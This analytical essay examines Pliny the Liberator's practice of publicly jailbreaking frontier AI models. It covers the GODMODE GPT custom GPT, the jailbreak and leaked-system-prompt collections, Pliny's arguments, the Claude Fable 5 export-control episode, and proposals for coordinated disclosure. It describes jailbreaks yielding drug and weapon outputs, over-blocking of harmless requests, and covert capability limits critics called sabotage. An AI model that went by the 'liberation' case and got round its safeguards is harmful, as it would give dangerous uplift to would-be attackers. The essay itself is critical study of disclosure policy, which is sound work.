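# Pliny the Liberator's case for publicly jailbreaking frontier AI models

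## Who Pliny is, what Pliny publishes and who has paid for it

Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of a hacker who gets new AI models to produce material their makers have blocked and publishes the results, usually within hours or days of a model's release. Pliny targets frontier models, the most capable available at a given time, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Pliny posts mainly on the social network X, as @elder_plinius, and earlier used the name Pliny the Prompter. Pliny defends the practice by arguing that people and AI systems should be free of such restrictions, that public attacks make AI safer, and that the restrictions do not work.

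### Guardrails, jailbreaks and red-teaming

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is trained on an enormous body of text, some of it dangerous or unpleasant. Developers therefore add guardrails to make the model refuse certain requests. They train the model further to decline these requests, and they put a set of instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation, where users do not normally see it. Some developers also run a classifier, a separate model that blocks inputs or outputs it flags as harmful.

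AI models refuse many requests that have nothing to do with weapons or crime. When OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024, users could upload an X-ray, but ChatGPT would not try to diagnose the patient. According to VentureBeat (2024), it would do so for anyone who used the jailbreak Pliny posted the same day. It is easy to see why a worried patient would ask and why a company would be cautious, since somebody might believe a wrong reading.

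A jailbreak is an input, or series of inputs, that gets a model to give answers its guardrails are meant to block. A jailbreaker can use the ordinary chat window, without breaking into the company's computers or altering the model. The word comes from phones. VentureBeat compares the AI jailbreaking scene to the one that grew up around the iPhone more than a decade earlier, when amateurs raced to remove Apple's restrictions after each software update so they could install what they liked. But people who jailbroke an iPhone generally owned it, whereas ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's systems and under OpenAI's terms.

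A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, whereas an ordinary one may work for only one question. Publishing a universal jailbreak is more serious because a stranger can use the same text for purposes its author never considered. The page for *Jailbreaking AGI*, Latent Space's podcast interview with Pliny and a collaborator called John V, describes universal jailbreaks as "skeleton keys" and credits them with making Pliny's reputation.

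Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. AI companies pay people to do it, and Pliny uses the term too. *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker* (Tom's Hardware, 2024) distinguishes red-teamers who help companies find weak points, as traditional "white hat" hackers do, from those who want every AI tool unlocked for every user. Pliny claims both aims. Both groups can use the same attack, but they differ in whom they tell and how soon.

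### Career and communities

When VentureBeat asked in 2024 about any earlier experience with jailbreaking of any kind, Pliny answered "nope!" and said the work had begun about nine months before. Pliny listed the skills involved as creativity, pattern-watching and practice, helped by broad general knowledge and intuition. One of Pliny's motives was an intense dislike of being told that something can't be done.

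Pliny's Discord server, a group chat called BASI PROMPT1NG, seems to date from 2023, but the month is unclear. VentureBeat gives May 2023, which is earlier than "nine months ago" allows. Pliny also recalled that the first members, a handful of friends from Twitter, challenged one another to leak the instructions of custom GPTs, which OpenAI introduced only in November 2023. "BASI" appears to stand for "benevolent ASI" (artificial superintelligence), since Pliny said the group's ultimate aim was to bring that about. Its nearer aims were to teach people about jailbreaking and to advance red-teaming.

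The server grew from that handful to 40,000 members, according to the podcast Latent Space. The podcast's page names John V, who came from prompt engineering and computer vision, as a co-founder. It also says that Pliny leads BT6, a group of 28 "operators" admitted in two cohorts after checks on their skill and integrity. BT6 describes its work as white-hat hacking and only takes part in projects whose data can be open-sourced. Its members have lost paid work because of that rule, and it was one reason Pliny refused to enter a bounty contest at Anthropic.

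The name honours Pliny the Elder, the Roman naturalist, encyclopedist and admiral who died in the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79. Speaking to VentureBeat, Pliny praised the Roman's curiosity and bravery, especially his decision to sail towards the volcano to observe it and to rescue friends on the shore. Pliny also likes the beer called Pliny the Elder.

Most people encounter Pliny's work through posts on X. Each post opens with "JAILBREAK ALERT", followed by a line with the developer's name and "PWNED" (gamers' and hackers' slang for "beaten"), then a line with the model's name and "LIBERATED". The rest is comments and screenshots of the model's output. Speed is much of the posts' appeal. OpenAI presented GPT-4o at around 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and VentureBeat timed Pliny's jailbreak of it at 2:29 that afternoon.

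TIME (2025) included Pliny in the TIME100 AI, its annual list of the most influential people in artificial intelligence, in its issue of 8 September 2025. The entry is titled "Digital jailbreaker" and appears among the "Thinkers". In it, TIME credits Pliny with more than 100,000 followers on X and with making models misbehave "mere hours after release", and mentions jailbreaking workshops with members on Discord. TIME chose people for their influence and took no side on guardrails in the list. The same group of short profiles includes Jared Kaplan, the Anthropic co-founder whose duties included measuring the dangers of new models and enforcing the rules meant to contain them.

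### L1B3RT4S and CL4R1T4S

Posts on X soon become hard to find. The lasting record is on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code and text. Pliny keeps two easily confused collections there, both with Latin names in "leetspeak", an old internet habit of replacing letters with digits.

L1B3RT4S (*libertas*, freedom) is a public collection of jailbreak prompts, which are meant to get a model past its guardrails. The prompts are sorted by developer. CL4R1T4S (*claritas*, clarity) collects leaked system prompts, the hidden instructions that companies write for their own products, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude and several coding assistants. Reading a system prompt doesn't unlock anything by itself, though an attacker might find it informative.

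Pliny justifies the second collection, *CL4R1T4S*, on grounds of transparency. Pliny writes that system prompts determine what an AI cannot say, which persona it adopts and which political or ethical assumptions it starts from, so people who do not know those instructions are "not talking to a neutral intelligence". A person could accept this argument while rejecting everything in L1B3RT4S. Pliny asks outsiders to send in what they have extracted, with the model's version, the date if they know it, and any notes.

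GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again, are a rough measure of both collections' reach. SourcePulse's *L1B3RT4S*, an entry in an index of GitHub projects, lists 12,818 stars for that collection, 1,345 of them from the preceding 30 days. The entry is undated, but it lists CL4R1T4S as six months old, and Ecosyste.ms' *CL4R1T4S*, from another index, dates that collection's creation to 4 March 2025, so the count must come from about September 2025. SourcePulse lists L1B3RT4S as one year old, which would mean it began around 2024.

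| Collection | Date of count | Stars | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1B3RT4S | about September 2025 | 12,818 | SourcePulse |
| CL4R1T4S | 24 April 2025 | 1,346 | Ecosyste.ms |
| CL4R1T4S | about September 2025 | about 10,000 | SourcePulse |

MeshKore's *CL4R1T4S* (2026), an entry in a directory of AI projects, lists CL4R1T4S as having 14,140 stars by 15 May 2026. These are large audiences for collections of plain text, but star counts are a poor guide to use, because people can star a public collection without trying a prompt, or read and copy from it without leaving a star.

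### GODMODE GPT and the account ban

In May 2024 Pliny removed the need for users to find a published jailbreak, copy its text and perhaps adjust it when it failed.

OpenAI lets customers build and share custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own standing instructions. On 29 May 2024, sixteen days after GPT-4o's release, Pliny used OpenAI's editor to build one with a built-in jailbreak, named it GODMODE GPT and announced it on X. Anyone who opened it could get answers to much of what ordinary ChatGPT refused, without knowing how to jailbreak it. TweakTown's *Hacker releases jailbroken version of ChatGPT called 'Godmode GPT'* quotes the announcement as promising AI "the way it was always meant to be: free". Pliny claimed that it got round "most guardrails". Tom's Hardware wrote that it bypassed all of them, which nobody had shown.

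Pliny's thread included screenshots of the model giving instructions for making an illegal drug and an incendiary weapon. The post spread on X, and the news site Futurism tried the tool while it was still up. BGR reports that Futurism's staff got help with a drug request and with hot-wiring a car. At least one outside party therefore confirmed that GODMODE GPT worked, so readers don't have to rely on Pliny's screenshots alone. Neither test shows that the instructions were accurate or complete. BGR's writer thought a person could probably find such information online anyway, only more slowly.

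OpenAI took GODMODE GPT down within hours of it appearing. The company told Futurism that it was aware of the GPT and had "taken action due to a violation of our policies". It did not answer Futurism's question about how the jailbreak worked. Tom's Hardware presents the removal as a response to the publicity. The timing makes that plausible, but OpenAI did not say what had alerted it.

OpenAI's ordinary procedure leaves several possibilities open. According to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company looks for problematic GPTs with automated tools and accepts reports from people. It can stop a GPT's distribution, after which the builder may edit the GPT or appeal. It reserves banning the builder's account for egregious behaviour in "a very limited set of circumstances".

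Pliny seems to have avoided that penalty for some time. In the 2024 interview with VentureBeat, Pliny reported plenty of warnings from AI companies but no bans, and said that companies which had been in touch were "quite impressed". In 2025 OpenAI banned Pliny's account, then reinstated it. The reversal shows that OpenAI was willing to have Pliny back as a customer, but it is weak evidence that the company permitted Pliny to publish jailbreaks. In its response to GODMODE GPT, OpenAI had already shown that it considered at least one of them a breach of its rules.

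### The money

Pliny publishes jailbreaks for free. In 2024 Pliny told VentureBeat that contract work, "including some red teaming", covered living expenses, but did not name the clients. A prominent Silicon Valley investor has since provided some of Pliny's support.

In August 2024 Pliny thanked Marc Andreessen in a post on X for a "no-strings-attached grant". Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm with large interests in AI. The description of the grant is Pliny's, and it leaves unclear what Andreessen hoped the money would achieve.

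The second grant is better documented because the firm announced it. On 26 June 2025, *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) named Pliny as one of eight recipients in the third round of Andreessen Horowitz's Open Source AI Grants. The programme provides "grant funding (not an investment)" to "hackers, researchers, and small teams" who work on AI outside the major laboratories. The announcement gives no amount for any of the eight grants, and the amount of Andreessen's grant of the previous August does not appear to be public either.

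Radovanovic and Bornstein write that the grant round was about understanding what frontier models can do and "testing their boundaries". They group Pliny with two other experimenters, Janus and the project truth_terminal, whose work often reveals "unexpected capabilities". Pliny's entry reads "researching AI system boundaries and prompt engineering techniques". Other grants went to the makers of standard tests for AI models and to teams building software for running models.

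The announcement is mildly worded and does not mention jailbreaks, guardrails or the publication of either. By then the GODMODE GPT episode was a year old and anyone could read L1B3RT4S, so the staff who picked Pliny for a grant almost certainly knew what the "techniques" were for. Their choice suggests that they did not consider public jailbreaking disqualifying and that they thought the exploration valuable.

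The funding doesn't show that the backers share Pliny's position. A backer could pay for the discovery of hidden capabilities and still think that the prompts should go to the developer first, or that guardrails are worth having. Even the reason stated in the firm's announcement may not be its official view, since a notice beneath the announcement attributes opinions in such posts to the individual staff members who express them, not to the firm's investment-management arm. A grant from Andreessen without conditions would have left Pliny free to publish or to stop publishing.

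## The argument from freedom

Pliny uses "liberation" for at least three things: giving users access to everything a model can do, letting information circulate, and releasing the model itself. A person can want one of these without wanting the others.

On the Latent Space podcast in December 2025, Pliny spoke of getting past whatever keeps people from "the type of output that you're looking for as a user". Pliny also made a broader claim, calling liberation "central" to the work and tying it to freedom of information and freedom of speech. In another podcast interview that month (TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 849 transcript*, 2025), Pliny repeated the old hackers' slogan that information wants to be free, then added that it probably should be "in most cases". Pliny allowed for a few exceptions but didn't name them.

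Pliny told VentureBeat in 2024 that finding a jailbreak felt like "liberating the AI", and that it would probably be better to remove the "chains". On TWiT, Pliny's message to the companies was "set him free". In June 2026 Pliny announced on X that Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, had been "liberated", according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

Pliny connects the three senses through the idea of an "exocortex", an outer brain. On TWiT, Pliny said that more than a billion people now use chatbots to make decisions without being able to see how the chatbots work. On Latent Space, Pliny predicted a symbiosis of human and machine minds in which "the degree to which one half is free will reflect in the other". If so, anyone who restricts the model also restricts the person using it. That seems too strong for someone who uses a chatbot occasionally, but someone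 who asks one model most of their questions may never notice what it leaves out. This is a better argument for the transparency Pliny seeks with CL4R1T4S than for abolishing the restrictions.

### The premises

Pliny's case on behalf of users is roughly that models hold useful knowledge and guardrails keep people from some of it, even for purposes nobody objects to. Pliny argues that a few companies should not decide what everyone else may ask, so removing the restrictions is a public good.

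There is decent evidence that guardrails get in the way of legitimate work. Pliny gave VentureBeat the examples of humour, songs, and medical and financial analysis. On TWiT, Pliny described a university chemist, also the head of a non-profit working on AI research agents, who had to stop using Claude because its classifier kept refusing harmless requests. Pliny jailbroke the model to get the information the chemist needed, and remarked that Anthropic had trained the model on it. Pliny told the story from memory and named nobody, but Anthropic has since acknowledged blocking harmless science on a far larger scale.

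Pliny objected that the companies see themselves as arbiters "of morality itself", and called this a slippery slope. But Pliny is as unelected as the companies are, and publishing a universal jailbreak is also one party's decision about what everyone can get from a model.

The conclusion goes further than the premises, which would support narrower guardrails, published rules, or an outside body to hear complaints. To justify removing the restrictions altogether, Pliny needs to show that the good done by unrestricted access outweighs the harm. Pliny concedes, with the phrase "in most cases," that sometimes it does not, and a universal jailbreak removes the restrictions in those cases too.

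### Is it censorship?

In *elder-plinius*, a note written after hearing the TWiT interview, Downes (2025) asks whether guardrails censor the people who use AI as well as the AI. The answer depends a lot on who imposes the restriction and what alternatives users have.

A government that forbids chatbots from discussing a subject is censoring in the ordinary sense, because every supplier has to obey. In the United States, such a ban would raise constitutional questions even if a chatbot has no right to free speech. A speaker in the Hoover Institution's *AI And Free Speech* notes that the Supreme Court has recognised listeners' interest in receiving ideas. The speaker prefers to focus on what the government is doing and why, an approach Elena Kagan wrote about before joining the Court. Under that approach, it matters whether the government is trying to prevent a harm that comes about through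 speech.

Jeff Jarvis, a co-host of the TWiT programme, compared Pliny's situation to a dispute in Italy in the 1470s, when a scholar was so offended by a printed edition of Pliny the Elder that he asked the Pope to have all printing checked before it left the press. Pliny called the analogy perfect. It fits a state ban much better than it fits Anthropic, which has no power over what others publish.

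A publisher that turns down a manuscript is using its own freedom, and the author can try another publisher. A company that limits its own model can make the same defence. But people use chatbots for nearly everything, which makes a chatbot more like a telephone than a publisher. In the FIRE interview *'Private Censorship' with J.P. Messina*, Messina says people are rightly uneasy at the idea of AT&T refusing service to a neo-Nazi, since he then couldn't call to arrange to take his grandmother to hospital either. AI guardrails are milder than a refusal of service, because they usually block a request and leave the customer free to ask something else. But they are also more intrusive, because a classifier has to inspect what people write, and most of us would object to a phone company that listened in.

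The charge of censorship gets stronger as the number of suppliers falls. If one company of many declines to discuss toxicology, a toxicologist can switch, but if the three or four companies with the best models all decline, the toxicologist loses access to the best tools without any legislature having voted on it. "Private censorship" seems a fair name for that, though it may still be justified. Pliny argues elsewhere that guardrails are futile because people can switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. That argument weakens the charge of censorship, because companies have less power to censor when switching is easier.

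### Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public because the model was so good at hacking. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with the restricted Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered it instead.

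The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means extracting a model's capabilities for use elsewhere. The Decoder (2026) reported that more than 95 per cent of sessions were unaffected. That figure includes sessions unrelated to these subjects, so it is little guide to how often biologists ran into the filter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was passed to the weaker model the day after the launch, but got a normal answer a day later. According to the article, Fable 5's filters are almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

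Pliny complained of "thought police" and of restrictions that shut researchers out. Pliny had made the second complaint on TWiT six months earlier, saying that even well-known independent researchers struggle to get access to models without guardrails.

Other researchers were angrier about a restriction that users could not see. Anthropic's 319-page system card, the technical document released with the model, disclosed that Fable 5 would be less effective on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as designing the systems used to train large models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the company's explanation that recent models can speed up AI development and that its terms already forbade using Claude to build competitors. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the hidden restriction "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House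 adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile". Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported accusations of "secret sabotage".

Anthropic backed down late the next day. It would still divert such requests to Opus 4.8, but it would do so openly. Willison (2026) quotes the company's statement to WIRED in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*: "We made the wrong tradeoff." Willison welcomed the change but wanted the whole category of restriction removed. Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, praised the speed of the correction but said that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

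This episode supports Pliny's case better than the question about protein does. People annoyed by a clumsy filter can see it and go elsewhere, while a hidden filter leaves them with a bad answer they have no reason to doubt. Here the company also had a commercial interest in the result. But most of the outcry was about the secrecy, and Anthropic could address that complaint without unlocking anything.

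Anthropic gave a different reason for the visible restrictions. It told Fortune (2026) that unrestricted access to a model of this strength might make it easier to carry out advanced cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was releasing Fable 5 because it now had more confidence in its guardrails. On this account, the realistic alternative to a restricted Fable 5 was no public release, at least for a while.

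### What over-blocking proves

By August, Fable 5 was back online after the government order that Masnick (2026) describes in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, and Anthropic was ready to loosen the model's biology filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) admits that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In the company's tests, the new version diverted about 85 per cent fewer biology requests.

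Biology requests are hard to sort because good and bad projects can look alike. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Anthropic therefore blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. In a separate post proposing a severity scale for jailbreaks, Anthropic says it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

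A classifier can be very good even if nearly everyone it stops is innocent. Suppose, for illustration, that ten in every million biology questions come from someone planning harm. A classifier that catches all ten and wrongly stops only one per cent of the rest will also divert about 10,000 harmless questions. So stories of blocked students and chemists, however numerous, can't show that blocking is wrong in general. One has to compare the harm done by 10,000 weaker answers with the harm that would have come from answering the other ten questions.

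The 85 per cent cut shows that the original filter was far wider than it needed to be, as the critics said. It also shows that Anthropic could correct most of the excess and keep the guardrail. The company does not seem to object to biology questions as such. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, its later model Claude Opus 5 answers them without diverting them, because Anthropic considers the model less dangerous in that field.

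Professional biologists have the best remaining complaint. Fable 5 still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic concedes that this makes the model unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Its remedy is to give vetted scientists fuller access. That may well be sensible, but it lets a private company decide who counts as a scientist, and amateurs and researchers without an institution will probably struggle to qualify.

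### Drugs, explosives and malware

Most of Pliny's own demonstrations are on subjects where the argument from freedom is not strong. According to SecurityWeek, the Fable 5 examples covered cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. When asked on TWiT how to tell whether a jailbreak has worked, Pliny said a favourite test was to request a methamphetamine recipe, because the answer is easy to check.

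So the recipe is a useful yardstick because companies work so hard to block it. That fits the personal motive Pliny admits to. Pliny dislikes being told no, and told VentureBeat that each new jailbreak feels like "a personal victory" over the researchers and resources on the other side. A competitive motive doesn't make the argument wrong, but it may explain why Pliny publishes examples like the recipe rather than the chemist's questions, which would show much better that guardrails suppress valuable knowledge.

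The usual defence is that such facts are already public. Anthropic made a similar point about the Fable 5 examples, telling SecurityWeek that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information available in public sources and provided no meaningful uplift (the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from a model). This helps Pliny against the charge of recklessness, but it also weakens the claim to have liberated anything, since readers could have found the material without a jailbreak.

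The defence works for isolated facts, but less well for a model that picks out the relevant ones, puts them in order, explains them to a beginner and corrects the beginner's mistakes. Anthropic's severity scale reflects this. A jailbreak scores higher the further it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and lower if an expert still has to sort the good answers from the bad, since the attacker lacks that judgement. The score also depends on what is already public. In Anthropic's example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone else could find the flaw, but the same output scores zero today because every scanner detects it.

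A recipe in one of Pliny's screenshots may be no better than one in a library, and the screenshot can't show whether the same jailbreak would also give the user an hour of competent tutoring.

Pliny's other answer is to control materials and leave information alone. On TWiT, Pliny cited limits on buying pseudoephedrine, a decongestant used to make methamphetamine, as the right way to prevent the drug's manufacture. This approach is reasonable for drugs and explosives, though there is no obvious reason to choose only one kind of control. It is harder to apply to malware, because writing malware requires no comparable ingredient that could be restricted.

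### Freeing the model

Pliny also told VentureBeat that removing the "chains" would reduce the chance of "a future adversarial situation between humans and sentient AI". This argument has nothing to do with what users need, and a reader could reject it and still accept everything above.

The argument assumes that some future AI will be sentient, or at least have interests that people can injure, that it will regard the guardrails on earlier models as a wrong done to itself or its kind, and that grievance is a likely cause of conflict. An AI might just as well endanger people in pursuit of some goal, with no feelings about how anyone had treated it. A defender could reply that even a small chance of a conflict over grievances is worth guarding against, but Anthropic reasons the same way about biological weapons, and that reasoning supports the guardrails.

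A model's statements about itself are poor evidence of whether it has a mind. Pliny told TWiT of testing a voice model that "turned on me", repeating that it was trapped and wanted Pliny to feel its pain. Pliny found this disturbing but cited it as an example of "AI psychosis", the hold that such conversations can take on a person, not as proof of a mind. Human writing contains many pleas from captives, and a model trained on it could produce one without feeling anything. Anthropic assesses the welfare of its models, partly by talking to them. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos*, one of those models, Mythos Preview, told the company's welfare team that its assessments could not be trusted.

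Even if a model does have preferences, a jailbreak is an odd way to free it. The user supplies text designed to make the model do what the user asks. The model gains no power to choose its work, to decline or to leave. Pliny used the phrase "steered chaos" on Latent Space, and it is the user who steers. Training produced both the model's refusals and its answers, so it is unclear why the answers should count as the model's true self and the refusals as a restraint on it. If a sentient model preferred to refuse, a jailbreak would override that preference.

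Pliny sees the relationship more warmly, as "forming bonds with this alien intelligence". But the only sign that the model welcomes the bond is its output, and Pliny wrote the prompt to get that output.

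## The argument from security

Pliny's second argument is that public jailbreaking makes AI safer. In the 2024 interview with VentureBeat, Pliny called it "a public service" and said of the AI companies, "in a way we're helping do their job for them". To people who find jailbreaking dangerous or unethical, Pliny replied that "offense is the best defense". Pliny argued that red-teaming, "when done responsibly", is the best chance of finding harmful flaws and patching them before they get out of hand.

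The security argument justifies posting a jailbreak on the day of a model's release only if finding flaws helps the model's defenders, developers fix the flaws that jailbreakers publish, immediate publication works better than a private report, and publication adds little danger of its own.

Hardly anyone disputes that finding flaws helps, and AI companies pay outsiders to find and report them through bug bounties. How much one more jailbreak helps is less clear. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, using combinations of simple public techniques. Where flaws are that common, closing one may not slow an attacker much. But they write that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks, in which case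 even one more example could be useful.

### Do developers repair what Pliny publishes?

In an interview with VentureBeat, Pliny offered patching as the reason for the work but also said that it doesn't really happen. Asked how soon companies fixed the jailbreaks, Pliny answered that, as far as Pliny knew, none had ever been "fully patched". Pliny said that if someone complained that a prompt had stopped working, a few retries or a couple of changed words would get it working again.

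VentureBeat reported that OpenAI did patch the GPT-4o jailbreak of May 2024. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI blocked that particular text without fixing the underlying weakness. *New OpenAI models are jailbroken on day 1* (Gülen, 2025) gives some support to this reading. It reports that Pliny's method against new OpenAI models in August 2025 was basically the one that had worked on GPT-4o fifteen months earlier.

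Better evidence of repair comes from 2026. 0DIN, a security company, ran its catalogue of known jailbreaks against three successive Anthropic models and found that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because Fable 5 went offline before the testing was complete. 0DIN also promotes a scanner for this kind of test. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, as significantly harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and mentions a programme of internal and external testing and repair.

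Developers seem to be getting better at resisting known attacks, and Pliny's 2024 remark may be out of date. This doesn't show how much Pliny's posts contributed, since developers also learn from their own staff and from testers who report privately.

### Awareness instead of repair

A defender of Pliny could answer that the main benefit was always to the public, which learns that a model is easier to misuse than its maker suggested, and that repair was secondary. Pliny told VentureBeat that another aim was to spread awareness of what current AI can really do.

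OpenAI's gpt-oss models are a good test of this. In early August 2025 the company released two open-weight models, its first since 2019, and emphasised how well they resisted jailbreaks. They did about as well on standard tests as its existing o4-mini model. OpenAI also opened a $500,000 red-teaming contest to find new risks in them. Pliny posted a jailbreak within hours, with screenshots about drugs, an incendiary weapon, a nerve agent and malware. Gülen thought that posting the findings openly instead of submitting them to OpenAI had probably affected Pliny's eligibility for the contest.

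The case for public awareness is strongest for open-weight models. OpenAI could not recall or repair copies of gpt-oss that people had already downloaded, so a private report would have helped only with later models. Anyone planning to build a product on gpt-oss had good reason to know immediately that its refusals were unreliable.

The post showed less about how dangerous the models were. Before the release, OpenAI had put the larger model through "worst-case fine-tuning" in biology and cybersecurity, deliberately training it towards harm to see how dangerous it could become. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the model stayed below the company's high-risk threshold. OpenAI's assessment of the danger had therefore already allowed for people getting past the refusals.

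Raising awareness also doesn't require publishing a working prompt. Pliny could announce a jailbreak and let a trusted outsider confirm it. Screenshots alone aren't enough, as the argument over Fable 5 showed. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treated the model's guardrails against cyberattacks as already beaten. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny had overcome only the model's own refusals, as can be done with nearly all language models, and not the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses. Most readers could not tell who was right. Publishing the prompt would let them check, which counts in its favour, but an independent tester could check without giving the prompt to everyone.

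### Telling the company first

In ordinary software security, the usual alternative to posting a flaw publicly is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately, gives the company an agreed time to repair it, and then publishes. Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave want the same for AI and argue that it barely exists there. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety research non-profit, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments.

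Their first complaint is that people who find jailbreaks often have nobody to report them to. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google points people to the feedback buttons in its products, which let users mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the method that produced it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply.

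Bounties that do cover chemical and biological weapons require researchers to be accepted and then sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to discuss jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without consent. OpenAI's covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. If the same jailbreak works on another company's model, it is unclear whether the researcher may warn that company.

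The developers also grade the flaws in their own models, often by unpublished criteria, although a successful universal jailbreak embarrasses them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from even acknowledging a report, because a written record could help someone prove negligence.

So Pliny has good reasons to distrust private reporting, and BT6's rule against closed work looks less eccentric as a result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that many jailbreakers publish on X instead of accepting silence. But they don't recommend it, and they write that posting a powerful jailbreak openly is unsafe because criminals could use it to collect dangerous information before the developer fixes it. Bad private channels are a reason to build better ones. In the meantime, they may excuse publishing a minor flaw, but they don't make it safer to publish a serious one.

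The two propose that companies narrow their non-disclosure agreements, publish their grading criteria, accept reports all year and share what they learn with each other. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them, warn every affected company and pay the finders. They base the clearinghouse on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software since 1988.

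### One jailbreak by three routes

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak on the day Company A releases a model, and the same text also works on a model from Company B. Suppose also that a fix takes two weeks and coordinated disclosure would allow up to 90 days before publication.

| Who learns of it | Same-day public post | Bounty with a non-disclosure agreement | Coordinated disclosure through a clearinghouse |
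|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Company B | Day 0 | Perhaps never | Day 0 |
| Government | Day 0 | Perhaps never | Day 0 |
| The public | Day 0, with the full prompt | Only if Company A consents | After the repair, or by day 90, in general terms |
| Would-be attackers | Day 0, with the full prompt | Not from the researcher | The same general account as the public |

The public post serves Company B's customers better than the bounty, because they might otherwise stay exposed for months without anyone at Company B knowing. It also puts Company A under pressure to act. But anybody can use the jailbreak for two weeks, or longer if the repair blocks only the exact wording.

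Coordinated disclosure avoids most of that. It needs a deadline, because otherwise Company A could leave the report unread. Even after the deadline, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the full prompt and the harmful outputs confidential and let the researcher describe the work only at a high level. This loses some of the openness that Pliny values, and outsiders must rely on the clearinghouse to say whether the repair works. Those losses seem clearly worth accepting for a flaw that could help someone build a weapon.

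None of the three routes protects anyone from an attacker who finds the same jailbreak independently. If that is likely, a long delay is also dangerous, so how quickly a company responds matters more than its promises of confidentiality.

### The events of June 2026

By the time Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours attacking its guardrails in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek. Pliny announced a jailbreak on 10 June. On 12 June the US government placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, which limit foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic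 Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The reporting suggests that Amazon prompted the order, although the dates also fit Pliny's viral post, which 0DIN named as the "proximate cause". Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of 11 June about a jailbreak its researchers had found. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Fortune (2026) adds that Amazon had already notified Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding during a White House call on another subject. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also links the order to Amazon's report.

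The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that the administration had asked Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to the company told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that it had not refused to resolve the issue.

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic reported that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the researchers had asked for the kind of help defenders normally want and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the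 findings.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The new classifier also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* records user complaints within days.

The repair was quick and well documented, and it followed a private report. But once the finding reached the White House, that report led to far more disruption than Pliny's public post had, even though the developer was told first, as critics of public jailbreaking recommend.

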